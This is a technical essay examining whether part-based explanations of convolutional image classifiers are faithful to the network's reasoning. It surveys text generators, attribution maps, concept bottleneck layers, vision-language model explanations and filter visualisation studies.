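# Can part-based explanations of convolutional image classifiers be checked against what the network learned?

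## What a part-based explanation claims about a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a class, such as "dog" or "cat". A convolutional neural network, the standard design for image classifiers through most of the 2010s, learns to do this from a large collection of pictures that people have already sorted into classes, so nobody writes its rules by hand. The output doesn't include a reason, so researchers have tried to supply explanations in everyday words. A common form lists parts of the object, such as "this is a dog because it has a face, legs and a tail". Such an explanation is easy to understand, but it is much harder to find out whether it is true of the network.

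The United States Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the idea early. It called for proposals on explainable AI in August 2016 and launched the programme in May 2017. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, by the programme's manager, David Gunning, illustrates the goal with a before-and-after drawing. The "before" network returns "This is a cat" with a probability of 0.93, while the "after" system returns "This is a cat" and adds "It has fur, whiskers, and claws". *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 article by Gunning and Aha, includes the same drawing.

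DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), suggested several ways to generate explanations like the cat sentence. One was to associate semantic information with features of the model. For the cat, that means finding a node that responds to whiskers and labelling it "whiskers". The same passage suggested training a second network to write explanations, much as other networks write image captions, without identifying what the first network's features mean. DARPA also invited methods that treat the network as a black box and "rationalize" plausible explanations of its behaviour. Any of these methods could produce the same words about fur and whiskers, but only the labelled node gives an investigator something inside the network to check.

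### From pixels to a class

A colour picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network's basic component is the filter, a small block of numbers (its weights) that slides across the grid. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and usually replaces a negative total with zero:

a(i, j) = max(0, b + Σ w(c, u, v) · x(c, i+u, j+v))

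Here x is the picture, w the filter's weights and b the constant. The sum runs over the colours c and the positions u and v within the filter. A large result means the patch of the picture at (i, j) matches the pattern in the weights. Researchers also call a filter a channel, a unit or a neuron.

The grid of results is the filter's feature map. In a worked example from the University of British Columbia, a 5-by-5-pixel filter crosses a 32-by-32 picture and produces a 28-by-28 map, because a window five pixels wide fits into a row of 32 at 28 positions. Six such filters produce six maps, which together form the input to the next layer. The filters in that layer detect combinations of the patterns that the first six detected.

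One value in the first map depends on 25 pixels. If a second layer of 5-by-5 filters sits directly on top, each of its values depends on a 9-by-9 region of pixels. Most networks also shrink the maps between layers, often by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. This step enlarges the region to 14 by 14. The region is called the value's receptive field, and it widens with every layer, which is why a course at Université Paris 1 describes stacked layers as capturing more complex patterns at larger spatial scales. In a photograph of ordinary size, only a filter deep in the network can cover a whole leg or face.

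The architecture allows filters to detect parts, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Teaching slides from the University of Calgary show a filter with the caption "Beak detector". The caption helps explain what a filter does, but the lecturer supplied it. We have to test by experiment whether a filter in a trained network fits such a description.

The network combines its last layer of features into one raw score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. With only two classes, a "cat" logit about 2.6 higher than the other gives the 0.93 probability in Gunning's drawing.

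Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, commonly −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. The penalty is about 0.07 at p = 0.93 and 2.3 at p = 0.10. The correct class is the only thing in this formula that a person supplies, and no term refers to parts such as whiskers or tails. Training may produce a whisker filter if that lowers the penalty, or a filter for the weave of the sofas cats lie on if that lowers it just as well. More specific classes do not solve this problem. ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train many of these networks, has classes for a wide variety of cat and dog breeds, as a student project at Carleton College notes, but a breed name contains no more information about where the ears are than "dog" does.

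People are often puzzled that the nodes of a dog classifier do not obviously match the wet nose, ears and fur by which they recognise a dog. A writer in Communications of the ACM asks why the nodes should match. However, a network that must separate hundreds of classes might well learn features for legs and heads, because these appear in many classes, keep their shape from picture to picture and provide useful evidence. Gunning's slides already included several units of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with an interpretation beside each. The training procedure neither requires nor rules out features for parts.

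### Three claims in one sentence

Read as a statement about the network, "dog, because of its face, legs and tail" contains three claims:

- The network has features that respond to faces, to legs and to tails.
- Whoever attached the words "face", "leg" and "tail" attached them to the right features.
- The network's decision on this picture depended on those features.

A feature here can be a single filter or any other quantity inside the network that researchers study as a unit, such as a weighted combination of filters. A part detector is a feature that responds reliably to one part and to little else.

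Google's *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks* makes all three claims when it describes a network that detects a "floppy ear" and traces how the detection raises the probability of "Labrador Retriever" or "Beagle". It claims that the network has a feature, that the name "floppy ear" fits it, and that the feature affects particular classes. If any of these claims is false, the explanation is wrong, but in a different way for each, as some invented cases show.

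Suppose a network classifies an image as "dog" based on its face detector and its tail detector. The explanation names both correctly but also mentions legs, because a text generator trained on human descriptions wrote it and people who describe dogs tend to mention legs. Nothing in the network responds to legs, so that word doesn't refer to any feature the network learned.

Now give the network all three detectors, and let the decision depend on all of them, but suppose that the person who labelled them mixed up legs and tail. The bare sentence survives the mistake by luck, since it lists both parts. It stops surviving as soon as the explanation adds weights. If the system reports that the tail counted for most of the score and the legs for little, a user who crops out the tail will expect the answer to change, and it will hardly move. (A more ordinary mistake would be a "tail" feature that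 in fact responds to leashes. If the network has no other feature for tails, that breaks the claim about naming and the claim about existence together.)

Finally, let the detectors exist and carry the right names, and let the network compute its dog logit like this:

dog = 0.1 × face + 0.1 × legs + 0.1 × tail + 2.5 × grass

In a photograph where each of the four features has the value 2, the logit is 5.6. Grass contributes 5.0 and the three parts together contribute 0.6. The network may have part detectors because they help distinguish other classes, such as foxes and wolves. They respond correctly to this dog but make almost no difference to the answer. This is probably the easiest of the three failures to miss, because anyone who inspects the features will find the part detectors that the explanation describes.

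The right name for a feature can be uncertain even when no annotator has made a mistake. In Salient ImageNet, a project that collected people's descriptions of network features, five annotators described a feature found with pictures of chihuahuas. Two said it focused on the ear, one on the animal, one on the face, and one on the edges of the dog with some spill into the background. Four of the five rated their confidence at 4, including those who chose the face and the edges.

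### Parts in the picture and parts in the network

People easily confuse these claims with a weaker one, that the picture shows a face, legs and a tail. The weaker claim is true of most photographs of cats, and anyone can confirm it without examining the network.

Some checks test only whether an explanation agrees with expert knowledge. *Greybox XAI* (2022) gives the example "It is a Rabbit because it has droopy ears and long fur". The paper counts this explanation as valid because both features belong to a set of reasons that experts would give for calling the animal a rabbit, and it counts an explanation with features from outside the set as invalid. This is a sensible test of whether an expert would accept the explanation, but a classifier that ignored ears could pass it.

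In Boston University's *Making Artificial Intelligence Intelligible*, computer scientist Kate Saenko gives the example of a system that classifies an object as a dog. The explanation may be that the object has ears, a tail and fur, she said, when the network may have actually learned that all white objects are dogs. If so, and the photograph shows a white dog, the ears, tail and fur are all visible, but the explanation is still wrong about why the network chose "dog".

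### Post hoc, faithful, plausible

Part-based explanations are usually post hoc, meaning they are derived from the classifier after training and don't change how it decides. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) contrasts post hoc explanation with transparency, which concerns how a model works, and reports an argument that a system can give justifications even when its internal procedures are unclear to the user.

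People do something similar. Peter Norvig, then head of research at Google, told a Sydney audience in 2017 that people decide first and produce an explanation when asked, and that it "may not be the true explanation". Simply Statistics' *The Machines Learn But We Don't* (2017) quotes the remark. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports his example of a refused loan. The bank says the applicant had too little collateral, but the real reason may be the applicant's skin colour, and the applicant cannot tell which from the explanation. Norvig preferred to look at the outputs across many decisions. That can expose bias in the bank's lending as a whole, but it would not tell the applicant why this loan was refused. A part-based explanation likewise concerns a single decision, the classification of one picture.

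The standard terms for this gap come from research on language systems. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. The white dog with its ears and tail is an example of plausibility without faithfulness. As an example of the reverse, Saenko imagines a network that has learned to output "woman" for any picture of a kitchen, because most of the kitchens in its training pictures had a woman in them. An explanation that pointed to the kitchen would be faithful, but a human judge would call it terrible.

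Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. They argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject comparison with human-provided correct answers, since an explanation method should work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes. When a network mistakes a fox for a dog, for example, there is no expert list of good reasons to compare with the explanation. The argument seems right for judges who see only the picture and the explanation, but people can still judge the results of an experiment on the network.

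For DARPA's programme, Gunning and Aha hold that researchers must assess an explanation's effectiveness by how much it helps its users, as measured by satisfaction, task performance, appropriate trust and the accuracy of the user's mental model. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a counterexample to such measures, in which a system highlights random content words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights are unrelated to how the system decided.

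DARPA's measures of the mental model include whether users can predict what the system will do, which comes closer to testing whether an explanation is true of the network. But a user who believes that the network relies on whiskers will correctly predict "cat" for nearly every ordinary photograph of a cat, even if the network relies on something else, because nearly all of them show whiskers. Testing that belief requires unusual pictures, such as a cat with its whiskers painted out. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on how methods of explainable AI fit together, says that a claim about a model's behaviour may require causal evidence and must still be worded so that the person who receives it can understand it.

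A short sentence cannot be a completely faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an interpretation is an approximation and so loses information by definition, and they prefer to judge faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. A method might be faithful enough for some models and tasks, or for some groups of similar inputs, but not for others. For example, a part-based explanation could hold for dogs in profile but fail for dogs curled up asleep.

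### Overlap, ablation and attribution

Checking the three claims takes measurements, and most of them build on a few simple ideas.

Researchers commonly compare a feature with a part using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Say a leg covers 100 pixels of a photograph and the feature is active over 80, with 60 pixels in common. Together they cover 120 pixels, so the IoU is 60/120, or 0.5. A perfect match scores 1. A feature that spreads too widely gets a low score, so one that is active over a whole dog of 1,000 pixels scores only 0.1 even though it covers the leg completely. IoU can also compare the set of pictures that contain a leg with the set that activate the feature. A high score supports the claim that a leg feature exists and that "leg" is a fair name for it, but it is not evidence that the classifier uses the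 feature.

Ablation tests whether the network uses a feature. The experimenter switches the feature off, usually by setting it to zero, and runs the rest of the network again. In the grass example, if the cat logit stays at 3.0 throughout, setting face, legs and tail all to zero lowers the dog logit from 5.6 to 5.0, and the answer is still "dog". Setting only grass to zero instead lowers the dog logit to 0.6, and the answer becomes "cat".

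The result is harder to interpret when features can substitute for one another. Suppose a network outputs "dog" whenever at least two of the three part features are active. When all three are active, the output changes only if at least two are switched off, so an experimenter who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. This conclusion wrongly assumes that each part contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg note that many tests of faithfulness on text rely on this assumption, which they do not necessarily endorse. A plain list of parts can lead readers to make the same assumption.

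An attribution map is a heat map that scores regions of the picture, rather than features, by their estimated influence on the class. One way to estimate this influence, described in Scientific American, is to cut up a photograph of a cat and feed the network one piece at a time to see whether the tail, paws, fur or "something unexpected" leads to the right class. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a testable claim about which parts of the input matter, so erasing the highest-scoring regions should change the decision. Saenko and her colleagues built an automatic check of this kind, in which a program obscures the highlighted regions and gives the altered picture back to the classifier.

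A map that passes shows that the decision depended on a region. If the region is the tail, the network may have used a tail detector, a feature for long fur, or one for the outline of a dog seen from behind. The map looks the same in each case, and the person reading it supplies the word "tail".

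## How part-based explanations are produced

The names of parts always come from outside the classifier, because its training images are labeled only with classes. Methods for producing part-based explanations differ in where they get the names and how closely they tie those names to the classifier's features.

### A text generator trained on human descriptions

One of DARPA's suggestions was a second network that writes explanations, much as other networks write captions. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016), partly funded by DARPA, describes an early one for birds. Its explanation for a photograph of a Kentucky warbler cites the bird's yellow color, black cheek patch and black crown.

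For each photograph, the generator receives the species that a bird classifier predicted and the 8,192 features that the classifier computed just before its final layer. It writes the explanation one word at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the features, the species and the words so far, and draws the next word using those probabilities.

The training data came from a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, each with five sentences written by people. Hendricks and colleagues stress that these people were describing the birds. The writers had not been asked to explain why a bird belonged to its species or why a network would assign it to that species.

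Training combines two penalties, which researchers call losses. The relevance loss is the familiar −log p, where p is now the probability the generator gave to the next word of a human sentence. It teaches the generator to describe what is in the picture. The discriminative loss favours sentences that identify the species. The generator writes a sentence, and a separate text classifier, which has no access to the picture, estimates the species from the words alone. The total to minimise is

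L = L_relevance − λ · E[p(correct species | sentence)]

where E is the average over sentences the generator might write and λ sets the balance between the two terms. "This is a white bird with grey wings" fits many species and earns little reward, while a red eye may earn more. The text classifier named the right species for only 22% of new human sentences, but this was enough to train the generator.

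Neither loss depends on how the bird classifier reached its decision. The generator receives the classifier's features as input, but it can use them merely as a description of the bird, including details that have no weight in the classifier's final layer.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguish "introspection" explanations, which describe how the network arrived at its output, from "justification" explanations, which show that the output is compatible with the visible evidence. "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation" is an introspection explanation, while a justification would say "because it has red eyes". They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision. It would therefore be unfair to fault the system for failing at introspection, but the word "because" makes it easy for a reader to mistake a justification for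 an account of how the network reached its output.

The researchers' own experiments show that the generator can write its sentences with little information from the network. Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the generator for 91 photographs. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78. The second-best version, at 2.92, received only the name of the species, so it wrote the same sentence for every photograph of that species. In another experiment, the researchers supplied the wrong species name. When a cliff swallow was labeled a painted bunting, the generator described it as having a red belly and a blue head.

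A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* by Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), adds a "phrase critic" to address sentences that mention attributes typical of the species but absent from the photograph. The original generator writes 100 candidate sentences, and a program splits each into phrases such as "red beak". Another network, trained on general photographs, finds the region that best matches each phrase. The critic then scores each whole sentence using the phrases, the regions and the quality of the matches. It was trained by comparing correct sentences with altered ones, in which "yellow belly" might be changed to "yellow beak".

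On 2,000 test photographs, human annotators judged every phrase correct in 52.10% of the original generator's sentences and in 61.97% of the sentences produced with the critic (the paper's running text gives slightly lower figures for both). In one error, the system gave a red beak to a black-beaked bird that was holding a red fruit.

The critic compares the words with the image without using the bird classifier, so it strengthens only the weaker claim, that the parts are visible, and not the claims about the network. Hendricks and colleagues themselves call the output "rationalizations", as opposed to introspective explanations.

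### Heat maps with names attached

An attribution map at least starts from the classifier's own calculation. Grad-CAM, a popular method for convolutional networks, combines the feature maps of a late layer into one heat map:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ α(k) · a(k, i, j))

Here a(k, i, j) is the activation of filter k at position (i, j), and α(k) is the filter's weight, the average rate at which the class logit increases as the filter's activations increase. Because the map sums over all the filters, it doesn't show which of them made a region bright.

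The heat map is also coarse. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the last feature maps have 7 by 7 values for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Each value fills a block of 32 by 32 pixels on the heat map, although its receptive field is much larger. A dog's tail may fall within one or two blocks that also contain a lot of background.

A person can then name the bright regions by eye, or a program can do it with a part segmenter, a network trained to outline parts in photographs. The program can add up the heat inside each outline. Suppose a map contains 100 units of heat, with 45 inside a head outline of 300 pixels and 10 inside a tail outline of 20 pixels. The head ranks higher by total heat, but the tail ranks higher by heat per pixel (0.5 against 0.15). The programmer has to choose between these measures, and the choice can change the explanation even when the classifier stays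 the same. The other 45 units lie on the grass, and a program that has names only for parts will leave them out.

Even a perfect outline does not distinguish a tail from its long fur. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) gives another such pair, "snake body" and "scaly texture", which occupy nearly the same pixels.

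*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to heat maps in medicine and tests two ways of supplying the names on photographs of the retina. One uses a medical segmenter and the other a vision-language model, a network that takes pictures and text as input and writes text. The researchers altered regions of each photograph and recorded how the scores for concepts such as blood vessels changed. The segmenter located concepts better, but the vision-language model scored higher on their faithfulness measure for vessels. However, this measures how faithful the concept scores are to the altered photograph. A segmenter could reliably find vessels in a photograph even if a separate diagnostic network had classified it by a camera artefact.

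### A concept layer on a frozen network

Another approach gives the network a new ending. Researchers freeze the trained network, so that its weights no longer change, and keep it up to the features before its final layer. A new layer converts those features into scores for named concepts, such as "yellow belly", and a new final classifier computes the class from the concept scores alone. The result is a post hoc concept bottleneck model. In its simplest form,

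c = P · a and logits = W · c

where a is the list of features from the frozen network, P the concept layer, c the concept scores and W the weights of the final classifier. If the "tail" score is 3 and its weight for "dog" is 0.5, the tail contributes 1.5 to the dog logit. No text generator offers anything as exact.

However, the arithmetic describes the new classifier. The invented network had working detectors for face, legs and tail but classified dogs by grass. A researcher could fit concept scores for the three parts and train a new final classifier on them. This classifier would recognise dogs by their parts, and its explanations would correctly describe how it works, but the original network would still rely on grass. The explanation describes the system in use only if the new classifier replaces the old one.

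The concept layer also needs examples of each concept, which the task's data seldom include. Researchers either borrow another data set with labelled concepts or use a vision-language model to label the task's own pictures. Some methods instead factorise the activations into directions first and name them afterwards. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied whether layers made in these ways measure the concepts they are named after. They call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the intended concepts as accurately as possible on the task's pictures. This definition is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's, because it covers whether the concept can be read from the features and whether its name is right, but not whether the original classifier uses it.

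Developers usually judge these models by how often they get the class right. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that this is a poor test, because a layer of random numbers can pass it. A small example makes the reason clear. Let the network have two features, a₁ and a₂, and let its dog logit be 3a₁. Now define two meaningless scores and give them names:

"beak" = a₁ + a₂ and "tail" = a₁ − a₂

A new final classifier that computes 1.5 × "beak" + 1.5 × "tail" outputs 3a₁, exactly the original logit. Its explanation gives the beak and the tail equal weights, although both names are made up. This can also work for a large network if there are enough random scores, because the final classifier can undo the mixing. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the researchers found that layers with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than random layers of the same size.

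They then needed pictures whose concepts were known for certain, so they used Elements, their synthetic data set of objects that vary in shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. The task has 36 classes. They trained a separate concept layer on each of several sources of labels and attached two final classifiers to each layer. One classifier was trained in the usual way, and the other was a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concept scores are right. The fixed rule fails when the scores do not measure the concepts they are named after.

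| Source of the concept labels | Concepts predicted correctly | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on the task's pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on visually different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

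CLIP and DINOv3 supplied labels by scoring how well a picture matches a phrase, and Grounding DINO supplied them by drawing boxes around whatever the phrase names. The trained classifier reached at least 99% in every row. With Grounding DINO's labels, the fixed rule barely beat guessing, which would give about 3%. The 85% in that row is probably high because most concepts are absent from most pictures, so a layer that seldom predicts a concept is usually right.

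Random label errors did little harm because they tend to cancel out during training, but consistent errors change what the concept layer learns. If a labelling model reports "boat" whenever an image contains water, the concept layer learns to detect water under the label "boat". Errors cancel out only if they are uncorrelated with the network's features, and the errors of all three labelling models were correlated with them.

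The 4% figure should not be applied to ordinary photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's difficulty to its being trained on natural images but tested on geometric shapes against a white background. But when they checked 50 concepts on real bird photographs, all three models' label errors again correlated with the network's features.

They offer a way to check borrowed data sets without concept labels for the task. They train a simple classifier on the frozen network's features to distinguish the borrowed pictures from the task's pictures. The better it separates them, the less the concept layer should be trusted. This measure correlated with the layer's loss of accuracy at above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 on the birds.

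Even with 100% accurate concepts, the researchers found that the trained final classifier used extra information in the concept scores, a problem called leakage. A score for "red" can take many values, and small differences between them can contain information about the object's shape. The explanation would then attribute evidence to redness that came from something else.

### Asking a vision-language model

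Users can now easily give a vision-language model a photograph and a classifier's predicted class and ask for an explanation of the prediction, which will usually be fluent. The class name is the only information about the classifier that the model receives, whereas the bird generator of 2016 received the classifier's features. The model would therefore give the same explanation for any other network that made the same prediction.

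Some researchers test whether vision-language models can explain their own answers, which should be easier. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) use an image generator to edit the concepts a model cites, then ask the same question about the edited picture. If a cited concept mattered, the answer should change. On 120 questions about pictures, they found that the cited concepts differed substantially from those that affected the answers.

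*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compares explanations that eight models wrote after answering with reasoning they wrote before. The explanations were more faithful for every model. On one set of questions, they scored between 0.28 and 0.32, while the reasoning scored between 0.17 and 0.22. A cruder yes-or-no measure put every model above 0.9, so the same explanations can look excellent or weak depending on the test. If models struggle to explain their own decisions faithfully, there is little reason to expect them to do better with the decisions of a network they cannot access.

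Yamauchi and colleagues come closer to testing descriptions against another network. For each prediction by an image classifier they collected 130 candidate descriptions. A language model wrote 100 of them from the class name alone, and a vision-language model wrote 30 from the picture and the class. They then tested the descriptions in three steps:

1. They fitted a linear map from the classifier's features to the space in which CLIP compares pictures with texts.
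2. For each description they found the direction in the classifier's features that most quickly improves the match with the text.
3. They calculated whether a tiny step in that direction raises or lowers the logit of the predicted class.

For ResNet-50, a randomly chosen description pointed in a direction that lowered the logit in 85.5% of cases. Across the five classifiers tested, the figure ranged from 62% to 86%. So most of the descriptions failed the test, even though all of them were written to fit the class.

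I would not read this as an error rate for vision-language models. Most of the descriptions came from the language model, which never saw the picture. The direction also points away from the picture's current features as well as towards the text, which might lower the logit for many descriptions regardless of their content. Finally, the test can't be more reliable than the map to CLIP.

Yamauchi and colleagues' own method, FaithTrace, keeps the descriptions that raise the logit most, which lowers the failure rate for ResNet-50 to 3.6%. Much of that improvement comes from selecting descriptions by the same quantity that the test measures. The selected descriptions are still informative, because they often don't describe parts. For a goldfish, the method chose "glass aquarium". For a jay that the network had mistaken for a little blue heron, it chose "wetland habitat", and most of the heron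 pictures in the training data do show wetlands. Their earlier paper, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), gives an example that favours parts. For a network's "cat" prediction, matching text to the whole picture produced "cushions", while matching it to the features that mattered most for the decision produced "whisker spots".

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) instead connects a small language model directly to the classifier. The classifiers in the paper take pictures and text together, for example to judge whether a meme is offensive. The language model receives the classifier's internal features and learns from human explanations, as the bird generator did. It is also trained so that a copy of the classifier's final layers, given the language model's output, reaches the same decision as the classifier and reacts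 in the same way when the researchers swap activations between examples. This ties the language model's output to the classifier, but the copy works from the model's scores for every word in its vocabulary, not from the printed sentence. Those scores could encode the decision while the sentence gives some other reason, much like leakage in a concept layer.

The table compares the methods by the three claims in a part-based explanation. "Yes" means a method tries to support the claim, not that it succeeds.

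| Method | The network has a feature for the part | The feature has the right name | The decision depended on the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generator trained on human descriptions | No | No; the phrase critic checks words against the picture | No |
| Attribution map with named regions | No | No; the name belongs to a region of the picture | In part: for the region, not for a feature |
| Concept layer on a frozen network | Yes, as a combination of features | Yes, if true concept labels exist for the task's pictures | Only for the new final classifier |
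| Vision-language model given the picture and the class | No | No | No |
| Descriptions selected by their effect on the logit | In part: a direction is assigned to any text | In part: through the match with CLIP | Yes, for small changes to the features |
| Language model connected to the classifier's features | No | No | In part: for the word scores, not for the printed sentence |

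## Whether single filters detect parts

Much of the belief that networks learn part detectors comes from pictures of what filters respond to. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and looked for what made its filters respond most strongly. In the fourth layer, they found one filter for dog faces and another for birds' legs, although the training images were labelled only by class. Several later recognition systems assumed that filters correspond to parts. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested this assumption on 105 kinds of part and found reasonably reliable detectors for about a third of them, even after giving the filters a lot of help.

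### Tracing a response back to pixels

To see which pixels produced an activation, Zeiler and Fergus set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, one layer at a time:

1. They undid the max pooling, which had kept only the largest value in each small block. They had recorded where each largest value came from, so they could put values back in the same places.
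2. They replaced negative values with zero.
3. They applied the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value back over the region below it.

The result looks like a sketch of a small piece of the photograph that highlights the structures that contributed most to the activation. Zeiler and Fergus chose a random subset of filters, made these sketches for each filter's nine strongest activations, and printed them beside the matching patches of the photographs. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, and those in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards and dogs.

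The sketches can correct a wrong impression given by the patches. They showed that one fifth-layer filter was responding to grass in the background of its nine patches, which had seemed to have little in common because they showed different objects.

Running a network backwards like this is an approximation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows that it is effectively the same as computing a gradient, the rate at which the activation changes as each pixel changes, except in the second step. There, a gradient is set to zero wherever the original activation was zero, whereas Zeiler and Fergus's method sets a value to zero wherever it is negative on its way back. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method doesn't always work well in networks without max pooling, which have no recorded positions for it to use. ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, so the method may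 work poorly on it.

To check the sketches, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across three photographs. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct class and the activity of the fifth-layer filter that had responded most strongly to the uncovered picture. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, that filter responded to the dog's face. Covering the face reduced both the filter's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". When the face was hidden but a ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". In the other two photographs, the filter and the class probability depended on different things. On a car, the strongest filter responded to lettering, while the class probability depended most on the wheel. In a picture with several objects, the strongest filter responded to faces, but the class probability depended on a dog.

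Zeiler and Fergus also ran a test that did not involve picking out a filter. They covered the same part, such as the left eye, in five photographs of dogs facing the camera and recorded which features rose and which fell. If the network represents left eyes in some way, covering them should change its features in the same direction from one dog to the next. In the fifth layer, the score for disagreement between the dogs was 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose, against 0.107 for random regions of the dog. By the seventh layer there was almost no gap. Five dogs are a small sample, but the result suggests that the fifth layer contains some information about parts of the face, whether or not any single filter holds it.

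### The strongest responses are a small sample

The nine photographs that Zeiler and Fergus showed for a filter are fewer than one in 5,000 of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. A filter whose nine strongest responses all come from dog faces might respond nearly as strongly to teddy bears, cushions and loaves of bread, and none of these would appear among the nine.

Looking at photographs that activate a filter strongly helps people predict what else will activate it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on GoogLeNet, also called Inception-V1, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants photographs that activated a filter very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 92% of the time,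 compared with 50% for guessing. They did not do significantly better on filters the researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, so the result doesn't depend on choosing easy filters.

However, the new photographs also came from the two extremes. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same kind of test on nine networks with more than 1,900 participants. With extreme photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. For two of the networks, the researchers also drew test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a filter's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, even though a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the filter more than 99% of photographs do. People who have studied the photographs that activate a filter most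 therefore know little about its response to photographs just below them, and a part-based explanation has to hold for ordinary photographs.

### Images synthesised to excite a filter

Researchers can also inspect a filter by generating a picture that activates it strongly. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the filter's activation. Without constraints, the result looks like static, so researchers add some that make the picture smoother and easier to recognise. The finished picture may show a swirl of eyes and snouts, which a viewer may be tempted to label "dog face".

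Synthesised pictures help people less than photographs do. Borowski and colleagues found that participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised pictures and 92% of the time with photographs. In Zimmermann and colleagues' harder test, people who saw only synthesised pictures did little better than guessing.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a filter's synthesised picture can be unrelated to how the filter behaves on photographs. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose synthesised picture shows a donut. A small added classifier detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthesised picture, with 99.49% accuracy. The new unit copies an existing feather unit for photographs and a donut unit for synthesised pictures. The researchers did this for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, and the network's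 accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made all 512 filters in one layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same synthesised picture without changing the network's accuracy.

A circuit like this is unlikely to arise by accident, so the researchers also examined an ordinary Inception-V1. They synthesised an image for each class and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of that class. A score of 1 means that a synthesised cat is as similar to cat photographs as those photographs are to one another, and 0 means that it is no more similar than photographs of another class. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The synthesised cat therefore activates the cat unit by a largely different route through the network than a photograph of a cat does. The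 researchers tested class units because it is known what those are supposed to detect. Images synthesised for a filter in the middle of the network, such as one for legs, might match photographs more or less closely.

Two filters can have identical synthesised pictures but respond differently to other images. Suppose both reach their maximum of 10 on the same synthesised dog face and their minimum of 0 on the same blank wall, but one scores 9 on anything furry and the other scores 1. Only the second could be a face detector. Geirhos and colleagues prove more generally that, unless you already know a great deal about a unit, knowing where its activation is highest and lowest doesn't guarantee that you can correctly guess even whether a new picture's activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum.

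This result describes the worst case, and the 82% in Borowski's experiment shows that real filters often behave better. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend synthesised pictures for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) showed that someone who alters a network can change which pictures seem to explain its filters, whether those pictures are synthesised or are top-activating photographs from a data set.

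### Turning filters into part detectors

Testing how a filter responds to all photographs, not just the ones that activate it most strongly, requires photographs with marked parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used PASCAL-Part, a dataset in which people have outlined object parts pixel by pixel. After some cleanup, they had 105 kinds of part from 16 object classes, counting a cat's head and a horse's head separately.

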